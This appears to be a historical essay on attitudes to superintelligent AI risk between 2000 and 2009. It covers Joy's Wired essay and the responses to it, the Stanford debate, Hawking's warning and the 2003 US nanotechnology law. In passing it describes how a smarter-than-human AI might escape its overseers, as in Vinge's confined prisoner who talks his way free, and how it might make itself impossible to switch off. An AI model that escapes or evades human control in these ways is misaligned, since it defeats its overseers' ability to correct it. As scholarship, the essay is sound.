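# How worried were people about superintelligent AI in the mid-2000s?

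## The claim of complacency and how to test it

A superintelligence is a machine intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. People get their way with other animals mostly by outthinking them, and the worry is that a machine that outthought people might not do as they wish. This worry is familiar now, but people often say that in the mid-2000s, before the current wave of AI, almost nobody shared it, and that this was as true of AI researchers as of politicians and the public.

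The idea was forty years old by then. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine better than any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence an "intelligence explosion", and the hypothesis that it would happen now goes by that name. He was hopeful as well as wary. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, but added that it had better be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

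In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) took up Good's argument and complained that Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 and bring a runaway "beyond any hope of control" that might end in human extinction. He called this event the Singularity, a point after which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee. The word also appealed to optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the Singularity in 2045 and looked forward to it (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*).

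Most of the fear is about loss of control, when humans can no longer correct or stop the machines they have built. Vinge explained why locking the machine up might not help by comparing it to a person confined to a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. In the usual story, human-level AI comes before this stage. Such a machine can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. Each survey words human-level AI differently, and the wording matters a good deal.

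Around 2000 these ideas had a following among transhumanists, people who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits. The transhumanist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 and hoped to build "Friendly AI", his name for a superintelligence designed so that its goals stay good for humans. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and fellow transhumanist, wrote about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The dispute is over how far the worry spread beyond this group.

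### AI as people knew it in the 2000s

Someone who heard the words "artificial intelligence" in 2005 might well have thought of a robot vacuum cleaner. Each working AI program did one kind of job. *Winning car needs no driver*, a press article from about that year, lists the jobs: designing jet engines, spotting bank fraud, evaluating mortgage applications, vacuuming floors, and organising supplies for Wal-Mart and the Air Force. The year's great success was a race in which five robot vehicles drove themselves along a 132-mile course in the Nevada desert. Even then, the New York Times described AI as a field that "for decades has overpromised and underdelivered", in a report that pharos copied to a transhumanist mailing list in *Any progress towards AI at all?* (2005).

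That reputation came largely from the 1980s. Companies and governments had poured money into expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and the systems disappointed them. Researchers call a period of lost funding and credibility an "AI winter". They coined the phrase in 1984, near the top of the boom, to warn one another against overselling, according to Luke Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy. Many accounts include an earlier winter in the 1970s. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes it in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, arguing that the research community grew steadily through that decade. He accepts the later winter, which he calls "a two-decade slump" in another column for the magazine.

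By that reckoning the winter was still on in 2005, or only just ending. *Between the Booms* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM, 2024) reports that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, bottomed out around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Grants also became harder to get. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field, so research did not stop during the "winter", but it became less ambitious. Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, said, "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more."

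Some people also stopped using the name "AI". Haigh describes company groups that continued AI work under other labels after the bust; the rule-based programs of the 1980s came back in the 1990s as "business logic", and researchers who revived neural networks mostly called their work machine learning. People who kept the old name used it for different things. Bill Havens of the scheduling start-up Actenum told gihyo.jp's *Pacific Connection* in 2004 that AI "has splintered into various isolated sub-fields".

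All this makes the record of the decade harder to interpret. A member of the public who told a pollster that AI did not frighten her may have been thinking of telephone menus. A researcher whose grant depended on looking sober had good reason not to publish thoughts about superintelligence, even if he discussed them privately. Muehlhauser reads the histories as showing that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early promises had embarrassed them. What they discussed may differ from what they believed.

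### The claim and the people who make it

The strongest form of the claim is that before deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks) came to dominate AI in the years after 2012, almost nobody outside a few mailing lists worried that machines might become more capable than people and escape their control. On this view, the public knew the idea only from films, and AI researchers had either never thought about it or found it silly. Governments supposedly did nothing, and people wasted a decade in which they could have prepared.

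The written sources mostly make a weaker claim. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, say that concern existed "in some quarters" while in others people ignored the issues or considered them science fiction. They were describing 2012 and 2013, and people can hardly have paid more attention in the 2000s, though Bostrom was a participant as well as an observer. Burden and colleagues call most thinking on the subject before 2000 "extremely speculative". They also quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who in *Our Final Century* put Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond)" of the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture. Rees is weak evidence for the strong claim, because he cared enough about threats to humanity to write a book on them and had plainly read the people he doubted.

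*What Was Artificial Intelligence?*, a critical history of the field, tells the opposite story. It describes a public that had heard too much about superintelligence, both from enthusiasts who promised it as the next step in evolution and from science fiction that offered either deliverance or a robot apocalypse. In this account, the idea distracted people from the military and commercial interests that were paying for the research.

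Researchers had certainly met the idea that machines might take over. In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled sixty-seven British and American colleagues and asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom report that, of those who answered, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie did not report how many skipped the question, so these fractions may not reflect the views of the whole group. Still, a fair number of people working in or near machine intelligence said that machine takeover was a substantial risk three decades before the mid-2000s. Either their successors forgot this or they had some other reason for keeping quiet.

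### Three ways of being unconcerned

"Unconcerned" covers at least three states of mind. *Unawareness* means not having heard of the idea, *dismissal* means rejecting it, and *inaction* means accepting it but doing nothing.

Suppose a pollster telephones a software engineer named Ruth in 2006 and asks how much she worries that computers will one day outsmart people and escape their control. She says "Not much," and he ticks a box.

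Ruth may have answered "not much" because she has never considered the matter. She once saw a film about killer robots, but it did not occur to her that anyone took the idea seriously, and she says "not much" to any strange question from a stranger. Or she may have read Vinge and concluded that he is wrong, because she writes software for a living and knows how badly it works. Or she may think he is right and expect the machines in about forty years, but worry about her mortgage instead because she sees nothing an engineer in Ohio can do about them. The pollster would record the same answer in each case. To tell these cases apart, he would have to ask whether she had heard the idea before and how likely she thought it was.

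People also dismissed the danger for different reasons, some because they doubted that human-level AI would arrive soon and others because they doubted that it would do harm. The computer scientist Peter Kassan, writing in Skeptic magazine in the mid-2000s, thought human-level AI was "off in the distant future". Vinge had predicted that such critics would "have good press" for a while. Kurzweil had no doubt that the technology would arrive and thought that people would come through it very well. A survey that asks only when human-level AI will arrive puts Kassan and Kurzweil at opposite ends, although neither was very worried about it.

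The early literature contains an excuse for inaction. Vinge argued that even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, progress would continue, because no one would give up the competitive advantage of better automation. Someone who believed that could be thoroughly frightened and still see no point in acting. Good was more practical, and in 1970 he proposed an association to consider the implications of ultraintelligent machines. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, but the Singularity Institute was not founded until 2000.

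People in the mid-2000s were complacent in the ordinary sense only if they believed the warning about superintelligent AI and carried on as before. It makes little sense to blame those who had never heard of the danger. Those who rejected the warning may have had good reasons at the time, and any judgment of them should consider those reasons.

### What the evidence can show

The evidence from 2000 to 2009 comes from several kinds of sources, each with its own weakness: a magazine essay, a US statute, transhumanist writings, a handful of surveys, a panel that the main American association of AI researchers convened in 2008, newspaper articles, films and opinion polls.

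The only way to learn about the public at large is to poll a random sample. But many respondents make up their answers on the spot, as the first Ruth did, and a small change in wording can change what they say.

Expert surveys have a different problem. Their results depend on who counts as an expert and who replies, as Müller and Bostrom's own survey shows. They wrote to about 550 people in four groups and heard from 170. Of those who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, 65% replied, compared with 10% of the members of the Greek AI association. On average, the conference group put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, an existential catastrophe, at 24%, while the Greek researchers put it at 6% and a group drawn from the hundred most-cited authors in AI put it at 8%. The pooled figure was 18%, but about two thirds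 of the replies came from people who had attended those conferences, so it mostly reflects their views rather than those of AI researchers in general.

Müller and Bostrom worded their questionnaire more carefully than most. They avoided the terms "artificial intelligence" and "singularity", which they thought would tie it to particular camps, and asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was. There is much less evidence for the 2000s. Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on when human-level AI would arrive between Michie's in 1972 and one in 2005.

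Published texts can prove that an idea was available and that somebody held it, but they are poor evidence of how many people did. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level AI might come, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write about it. Press counts have a similar limit. A hundred newspaper articles on robot takeover show that readers could have come across the idea and that editors thought it would sell, but they don't measure how many people believed it.

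Spending is the best evidence of what people did. If a government spent nothing on the control of advanced AI, it did nothing about the problem, or at least nothing that cost money. But the lack of spending doesn't show why. The responsible official may never have heard of the problem, may have thought it ridiculous, or may have fully believed in it but needed the money for other things, such as hospitals.

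Hindsight bias can also distort a reader's judgment. It is the tendency, once we know how something turned out, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. To a reader in 2026, Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 looks shrewd and Brooks's remark looks short-sighted. But a sceptic in 2005 could point to earlier predictions that had failed. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and in 1970 he moved his ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years, a window that closed in 2004. It was reasonable to doubt the next date, but less reasonable to conclude that nobody needed to prepare. Good had argued in 1970 that even if the chance of an early arrival was small, the consequences would be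 so large that it was not too soon to think about them.

Muehlhauser admires the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI, but he admits that he can never know what he would have thought of it at the time.

A final difficulty is that people who shared the worry wrote most of the histories of it. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute for some years before he wrote his study. Contractors working with the same organisation, under its later name, collected the 65 forecasts he examined in that study. He warns that they may have found mainly what was easy for them to find, and 18 of the forecasts came from one close-knit group of futurists. People with this background can slant the story without being dishonest, because they remember the blank looks they got and naturally collect examples of predecessors who agreed with them.

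Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, is a good example of the second habit. It runs from Samuel Butler in 1863, who wanted every machine destroyed, through Alan Turing in 1951, who thought that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", to Vinge. It is excellent evidence that anyone who looked for the idea could find it. A reader objected that it was a "cherry picked set" which left out all the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the intelligence explosion before 1993. The reader reasonably answered that people seldom bother to rebut an idea until it becomes popular, so a lack of rebuttals may only mean that the people who disagreed wrote about other things.

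## Bill Joy's warning of 2000 and the replies to it

In April 2000 Wired, a magazine that usually celebrated new technology, ran a long cover story by Bill Joy arguing that new technology might wipe people out. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He had developed much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, helped create the programming language Java, and co-chaired a presidential committee on information technology. This background made him as likely as anyone outside the small transhumanist circle to get people to worry about superintelligent machines.

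### What frightened Joy

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a technology conference. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people were going to become robots or fuse with them, and Searle was objecting that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of such talk as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil and was startled to hear him argue that it might happen soon. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which he predicted near-immortality for people who merged with machines. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the danger.

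Joy was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski argued that machines could end up in control without seizing power or being deliberately given it. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until society became too complicated for anyone to run without them. By then "turning them off would amount to suicide". If people did keep control, he argued, a tiny elite would hold it and would have no use for everyone else. Readers of Kurzweil's book don't learn who wrote the passage until they turn the page. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane, but he "saw some merit in the reasoning" and began showing friends the passage and watching their reactions when they found out who had written it.

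Joy found similar predictions in *Robot*, a book by Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, which died out within a few thousand years once a land bridge let in better-adapted mammals from the north. In a completely free market, he argued, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Governments could tax the robots' output to support people, perhaps for a long while, but Moravec expected the robots to succeed us in the end. Joy's fear came largely from Moravec and Kurzweil, though both men looked forward to a future of this general kind.

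### Self-replication and the three technologies

Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which at its most ambitious means building machines molecule by molecule. He thought all three differed from earlier dangers such as bombs because their products, whether robots or microbes, could copy themselves. Twentieth-century weapons had also required rare materials, closely guarded information or large plants. Joy feared that the new technologies would require only knowledge, so that a small group or even one person could cause destruction on a scale that had once taken a state. Companies were doing most of the work on these technologies and had strong financial reasons to hurry.

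Joy's example from genetics was a "white plague", a designed disease that kills selectively, which he took from a novel by Frank Herbert. His example from nanotechnology was "gray goo", a mass of tiny machines that copy themselves without limit and consume the living world. Someone could release either on purpose or by accident, and neither would have to be intelligent.

Joy needed an extra argument for intelligent machines. He had expected improvements in computer chips to run into physical limits around 2010. Then a physicist friend told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical, and he concluded that progress could continue for another thirty years. He thought that by 2030 people could probably build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. An intelligent robot therefore seemed possible by then, and from there he saw "only a small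 step to a robot species" that could make evolved copies of itself.

The weakest part of Joy's essay is that it doesn't explain where the program for an intelligent machine would come from. A computer a million times faster is still not intelligent unless somebody knows what program to run on it. Joy admitted that in all his years of designing software and microprocessors, he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, because the software and hardware were so fragile. He took that fragility as a sign that the future would go worse than the enthusiasts imagined. That is a fair point about safety, but it is also a reason to doubt that the machines would arrive on schedule. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that chips do not get smarter just because they get faster. Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, called this short-sighted and replied that machines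 were already getting smarter. He shared Joy's concern about self-replicating technologies but disagreed with his remedy.

The essay also says little about an intelligence explosion, which had worried Good and Vinge in the older warnings. Joy's robots are dangerous mainly because they would multiply and compete with people, as microbes or weeds do. The opening pages are almost all about intelligent machines, so it was robots that alarmed him, but most of the detailed argument is about nanotechnology. When he goes through the technologies in turn, he spends four paragraphs on robotics, eight on genetic engineering and more than a dozen on nanotechnology. The only odds he quotes are for human extinction in general, not for machines taking over. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk at 30% or more, and Kurzweil thought humanity had a better than even chance of surviving.

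### Relinquishment

Joy considered two ways of living with the danger and rejected both. People could settle other planets, but they might take the problem with them. They could build defences, such as the nanotechnological "immune system" that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed for the biosphere, but that system might attack the biosphere itself. The only alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that were too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

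Joy had a precedent in the United States, which had given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. International treaties banning biological and chemical weapons had followed. He saw that his own proposal would be harder to carry out, because robots and engineered crops are commercial products. Inspectors would have to look inside private companies, which would want to protect their secrets. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it. Yet he never specified what research on computers or robots should stop. He was still working to make software more reliable, though he wrote that he could imagine someday feeling obliged to stop.

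Joy also complained that many people who knew about the dangers seemed "strangely silent". When he pressed them, they told him that experts had written about all this before. He replied that "knowing is not a rationale for not acting".

### How big the reaction was

Newspapers reported on the essay before the magazine went on sale. Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, told Washington Post readers that Joy foresaw "something like extinction" within two generations. The next day Markoff (2000) reported in the New York Times that Joy feared superintelligent machines that might compete with their makers for resources. Reuters opened its report with "supersmart machines" that force mankind into extinction, and the Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) opened in almost the same words. These two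 were the same story, so a count of articles would exaggerate how many journalists had thought about the matter, though not how many readers had come across it.

Three months later, Wired boasted in *Rants & Raves* (2000) that responses to Joy's essay had begun arriving within hours, that the Times of London had reported comparisons with Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, and that members of Congress and President Clinton's inner circle had joined the discussion. Wired had a commercial reason to exaggerate, but outsiders noticed the attention too. Karin (2000), the director of a supercomputing partnership, opened a reply in July by noting that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had been on CNN. Virginia Postrel, in *Joy, to the World*, called the essay childish and attributed the attention to Wired's "hype machine", but she did not deny that there was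 plenty of it. In October, Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, was still explaining the essay to readers of a local newspaper.

Wired printed letters from well-placed people. The Nobel laureates Harold Kroto and Mel Schwartz shared Joy's concern. The chair of computer science at the University of Washington called the article "extraordinary", and an officer of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences promised serious studies. Others were unmoved. Jennifer Pournelle of the University of California pointed out that nobody could yet write a word processor without bugs. Gregory Stock of UCLA thought that only a worldwide totalitarian regime could seriously delay the technologies, and wrote that "if we are one day to be transcended by machines, so be it".

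Several of the people who did worry focused on biology. Schwartz mentioned the cloning of sheep and pigs. Rich Gold, a manager at the Xerox research centre PARC, wanted people to treat genetic engineering as about as dangerous as plutonium, and wrote that "robots seem less worrisome to me". A reader could strongly agree with Joy without giving much thought to AI.

The response in Silicon Valley was cooler. *Valley to Bill Joy* (Chaudhry 2000), a Wired News report, describes it as a snore and quotes Joy as saying that there had been no "broad outpouring of concern within the industry" and that ordinary people seemed better able to get the point. His critics dismissed his warning for very different reasons. Moravec said that people would turn into robots and that this was "both inevitable and desirable". Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, called relinquishment foolish because other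 countries might develop the technology anyway. John Koza, who had pioneered a way of evolving computer programs, said that scientists had discussed these issues in the early 1990s.

All three had heard of the idea. Moravec accepted the forecast and welcomed it. Merkle made Vinge's old argument about competition, and Koza gave the "nothing new" reply that had annoyed Joy in the first place.

### The Stanford panel

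On 1 April 2000, while the essay was still on the newsstands, several of the same people met at Stanford University to debate whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised the event. The speakers were Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec, Merkle, Koza, the Wired editor Kevin Kelly, the astronomer Frank Drake and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms. The event was free and open to the public, according to the announcement that Zero Powers (2000) forwarded to a mailing list as *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?*. Kelly later wrote, in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, that "the question was serious", although the title and the April Fools' Day date could suggest a joke.

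The Saturday afternoon debate drew an overflow crowd of 700 to 800, according to the Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000). The man who wrote the account drove 250 miles each way to attend. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, called the event the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years when it advertised the recording in *controversial spiritual robots debate now online*.

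According to the attendee, Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel with people who already thought something like machine consciousness was possible, because he did not want another argument about whether it was. Kurzweil foresaw only improvement, and Moravec was gleeful. Merkle urged everyone to get to the new technologies before people with worse intentions did. Holland seemed to think the whole discussion was premature, because AI still needed its next real breakthrough. Joy was nearly alone in being alarmed. He worried that machines might have enormous processing power and no values to guide it.

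The afternoon went badly for Joy. Kurzweil read out a spoof press release in which Joy gave up all hardware and software development in case it harmed the world, and the audience laughed. When Joy asked Merkle whether nanotechnology was mainly an offensive or a defensive technology, Merkle dodged the question. But about half an hour after the joke, Kurzweil conceded that pursuing every kind of research without restraint was probably naive. Afterwards, people crowded around Joy in the hallway for most of an hour, according to the Ceptual Institute report, whose writer clearly sympathised with him.

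The panellists weren't a representative sample of AI researchers, because of how Hofstadter picked them. But the event does show that in 2000 several hundred people came to hear about machines replacing humanity, and that most of the experts on stage thought it might happen and were cheerful about it.

### "Don't count society out"

The most careful reply to Joy came from John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox and director of PARC, and Paul Duguid, a researcher on technology and society at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) began with nuclear power. In the 1950s, enthusiasts expected a small reactor in every home and pessimists expected an apocalypse. Neither happened, because environmentalists, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties greatly slowed nuclear development. Brown and Duguid argued that Joy had made the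 same mistake as those forecasters, looking only at how fast the technology was advancing and overlooking the social forces that could slow it.

Brown and Duguid gave the recent example of genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable a year earlier, before protests and boycotts forced Monsanto to suspend its research on sterile seeds. Nanotechnology was still almost entirely at the design stage. On robots, they judged that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the common sense or learning ability of a five-year-old. They accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that futurists take one real step and assume the rest are easy.

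This first reply did not deal with self-replication, the centre of Joy's case, but a longer one did, Brown and Duguid's *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They pointed out that replication depends on surroundings. An escaped seaweed spreads along a coast because the water suits it and nothing there eats it, and a virus that kills its host too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. They argued that artificial replicators would start out feeble and need carefully controlled surroundings, so people could stop them by changing those surroundings. They also warned against overreaction, giving the example of Malthus, whose exaggerated calculations that population must outrun food had helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor.

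Some of this criticism is fair. Joy's route from self-copying molecules to a robot species is a long series of unproved steps, and he gave little attention to how people had restrained technologies other than weapons. But Brown and Duguid overstated how far he had left society out. Treaties, inspections and professional codes are social institutions, and Joy wanted more of them. He complained that people weren't trying to steer, and he said outright that he did not think it was too late. Brown and Duguid called for "radically new institutions" and thought him right to raise the alarm. They and Joy disagreed mainly about whether society would respond in time without drastic measures.

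The nuclear example is less reassuring than it looks. A nuclear power station is large, expensive and easy to find, and opposition to nuclear power grew after accidents that were not global catastrophes. Joy was afraid of things that a few people could make without being noticed, and of accidents that nobody would get a chance to learn from. Restraints also worked much better on power stations than on nuclear weapons. Eminent and well-organised scientists tried to prevent an arms race in the 1940s and failed, as Joy had described at length.

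The argument from surroundings is good against gray goo but much weaker against a superintelligence. People can starve a mindless replicator of whatever it needs, but a machine smarter than they are might foresee this and prevent it, as Vinge's prisoner talks his way out of the house. People might also depend on the machine too heavily to cut it off, which was Kaczynski's point. Brown and Duguid scarcely discussed either possibility. They doubted that intelligent robots were coming, cited a vote to support this, and moved on to "unintelligent replication". Their case on AI therefore rests mostly on a forecast, which was sensible in 2000, when no program could hold a conversation, but doesn't help people decide what to do if it turns out to be wrong.

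Experts rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" on a scale from zero to five at Humanoids 2000, which MIT News' *Experts on humanoid robots discuss their creations' future* (2000) describes as the first international conference on humanoid robots. Brown and Duguid, citing the New York Times, report the result as zero. They do not say how many people voted. The voters built robots for a living, so they knew the difficulties but also had a reason to reassure people. The vote is still direct evidence that experts had encountered the idea and dismissed it.

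People could have strange reasons for dismissing the danger, which the number does not show. Rodney Brooks, who gave the opening talk at that conference, complained in the same year that reporters always asked him whether smart robots would take over the world. He answered in *People are Morphing into Machines* (2000) that this would never happen, because people would by then have merged with their machines and there would be no pure humans left to take over from. A robot-builder with that opinion could honestly vote zero while expecting the end of humanity as we know it. His complaint also suggests that reporters were asking about a robot takeover without any prompting from Joy.

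### Hawking's remarks of 2001

In September 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the German magazine Focus that computers were improving so quickly that they might overtake human intelligence. *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (Paton Walsh, 2001), in the Observer, quoted him as saying "the danger is real" that this intelligence would develop and "take over the world". The Independent also covered the interview, as did *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001), a report from Berlin.

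The reports match in substance but differ in detail. Computers double their performance "every month" in the Observer but every eighteen months in the Berlin report, which is closer to the truth. In *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, Angelica (2001) wrote on behalf of Kurzweil's website that the media had reported Hawking inaccurately, and published wording she had obtained from Hawking himself. That wording also contrasts fast computers with slow human genes, where one must wait about eighteen years to see the effect of a change.

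Hawking had told the press that machines might take over, but his solution had little in common with Joy's. He wanted humans to keep up with machines by improving themselves through genetic engineering and connecting their brains directly to computers, so that artificial brains would add to human intelligence and not oppose it. This meant speeding up genetic engineering, one of the technologies that Joy wanted to restrain. Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, called Hawking's view of machine progress "essentially on target".

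### Rees and Posner

Joy meanwhile kept speaking, though not always about machines. *Re: Bill Joy again* describes a talk in San Francisco in which he suggested that science should perhaps stop manipulating genes, even if gene therapy might save a child from cancer. The panel of experts had a real moral dilemma about biology to discuss.

Two books by established figures moved the emphasis in the same direction. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, argued in *Our Final Century* (2003) that civilisation had no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving to 2100. His estimate covers every danger he could think of, so it cannot be used to derive a probability of machines taking over. He was more specific about biology, and bet a thousand dollars that by 2020 a single act of bioterrorism or a single biological accident would cause a million casualties. He knew the arguments about superintelligence,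 but his remarks about the "visionary fringe" suggest that he did not put much weight on the people who made them.

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American federal judge Richard Posner used cost-benefit analysis to argue that even a very unlikely disaster can justify a good deal of spending if enough lives are at stake. Good had used similar reasoning about machines in 1970. Posner knew of the worry about superintelligent robots, but the four cases he chose to examine in detail were asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, global warming and bioterrorism.

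The general fear that technology could destroy humanity therefore lasted to the middle of the decade, including among respected people, but the fear of AI weakened. Joy had opened with intelligent machines, a wire story had led with them, and Hawking's warning was entirely about them, but the later books gave their most detailed treatment to dangers with a clearer mechanism. The excitement of spring 2000 led to little that would oblige anyone to act, although Congress passed a law on nanotechnology in 2003. Nobody adopted relinquishment. Kurzweil returned to intelligent machines in a 2005 book, but presented them mostly as good news. By then, a person who had followed the news since 2000 would probably have heard that robots might one day replace people, but would probably have been more afraid of smallpox.

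## Smarter-than-human AI in a US law of 2003

The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), or Public Law 108-153, is mostly about research budgets, but Section 2(b)(10) requires the national nanotechnology programme to make sure that people consider ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns as the technology develops. These concerns include possible uses of nanotechnology "in enhancing human intelligence and in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

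The nanotechnology law mentioned AI because people expected nanotechnology to supply the hardware. Joy had made that connection in 2000, and the House committee that handled the bill also thought nanotechnology was probably the future of computing. The clause is evidence that at least one government had heard of smarter-than-human machines, but its significance depends on who added it and whether it required anyone to act.

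### The hearing of April 2003

Sherwood Boehlert, the New York Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, introduced the House bill in February 2003 with Michael Honda, a California Democrat. They wanted to give a fast-growing research effort a permanent basis in law. The government had asked for $464 million for nanotechnology in 2001 and was asking for $849 million for 2004. The bill called in general terms for research on "societal and ethical concerns". The committee held a hearing on these concerns on 9 April and published the transcript as *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003).

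The briefing paper for the hearing summarised Joy's essay, along with *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 novel about tiny intelligent robots that copy themselves and hunt people. According to the paper, many experts had dismissed Joy's forecasts as science fiction, but he had started a debate. Boehlert said at the hearing that he did not share the fear of gray goo.

Several members seemed to worry more about public opposition than about the technology itself. Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat, warned that public distrust had harmed nuclear power, genetically modified food and stem cell therapies. Nick Smith, a Michigan Republican, complained about groups that tried to "create fear and paranoia" to raise money. These members saw research on societal concerns partly as a way to keep the public from rejecting nanotechnology, as had happened with modified crops in Europe.

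The committee heard four witnesses: Kurzweil; Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a centre on the environmental effects of nanotechnology at Rice University; Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute; and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute. Boehlert asked each for the most serious legitimate concern about nanotechnology. Kurzweil talked about self-replicating things, but thought engineered germs were the nearer danger. Colvin was worried about what tiny particles might do to health and the environment, and Winner was worried about irreversible harm. Peterson wanted more money for the near-term health questions and a study of whether molecular manufacturing was possible. None mentioned machine intelligence, although Kurzweil had written two books about it.

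### Sherman's question

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, brought it up. He apologised for having hours of things to say and only five minutes to say them, and then told the witnesses that "intelligence is the most explosive thing in the universe". People might give that title to nuclear fusion, he said, but intelligence had given them fusion. He recalled that less than a decade had separated Einstein's letter to Roosevelt from the need to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. He also imagined a Neanderthal meeting a Cro-Magnon and wondered whether the next intelligence would be "our prodigy or our competitor or a bit of both". (He probably meant "progeny".)

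Sherman asked each witness how many years it would take any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence that surpassed any known human's. He told them to pick a number large enough that nobody would hold them to it. Kurzweil said 26 years and Colvin said 45. Peterson said 25 to 30 and was surprised that the question had come up in Congress. Winner said he hoped it would never happen. He thought the public would be "profoundly distressed" to learn of such plans, and asked why taxpayers should pay for "an eventual race of post-humans". Kurzweil replied that the technology would enhance people rather than produce a successor species.

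These answers are weak evidence of expert opinion, because Kurzweil was the only AI specialist of the four and they had only a few seconds to think. Sherman had also mentioned genetic engineering as one route, so a person with a redesigned brain would have counted. Colvin's answer is still interesting because she was a sceptic, yet the number she gave fell within her students' lifetimes. She thought most schemes for self-replicating machines untenable, and later in the hearing she called worries about an intelligence taking over the world "very, very far out".

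Nobody in the discussion asked how people would keep control of such an intelligence. Sherman's remark about the Neanderthal suggests that he had seen the problem, but he asked about when the intelligence would arrive. Winner objected to replacing humanity at all, so making the replacements obedient would not have helped much. The other members took Sherman's speech in good humour. David Wu of Oregon joked that he had run into Sherman on Pennsylvania Avenue the week before and recognised a superior intelligence at once. Sherman had offered to buy the witnesses lunch, and Boehlert invited anyone in the audience to join them.

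### The amendments

Sherman had more success three weeks later, on 1 May, when the House Committee on Science met to amend the bill. The committee adopted two of his amendments by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted, as it reported in *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). One made clear that research on societal and ethical concerns had to cover environmental questions and "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence". The other required the National Academy of Sciences to study, within six years, whether safe nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines. The topics for that study included self-replicating machines, "human brain extenders" and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI.

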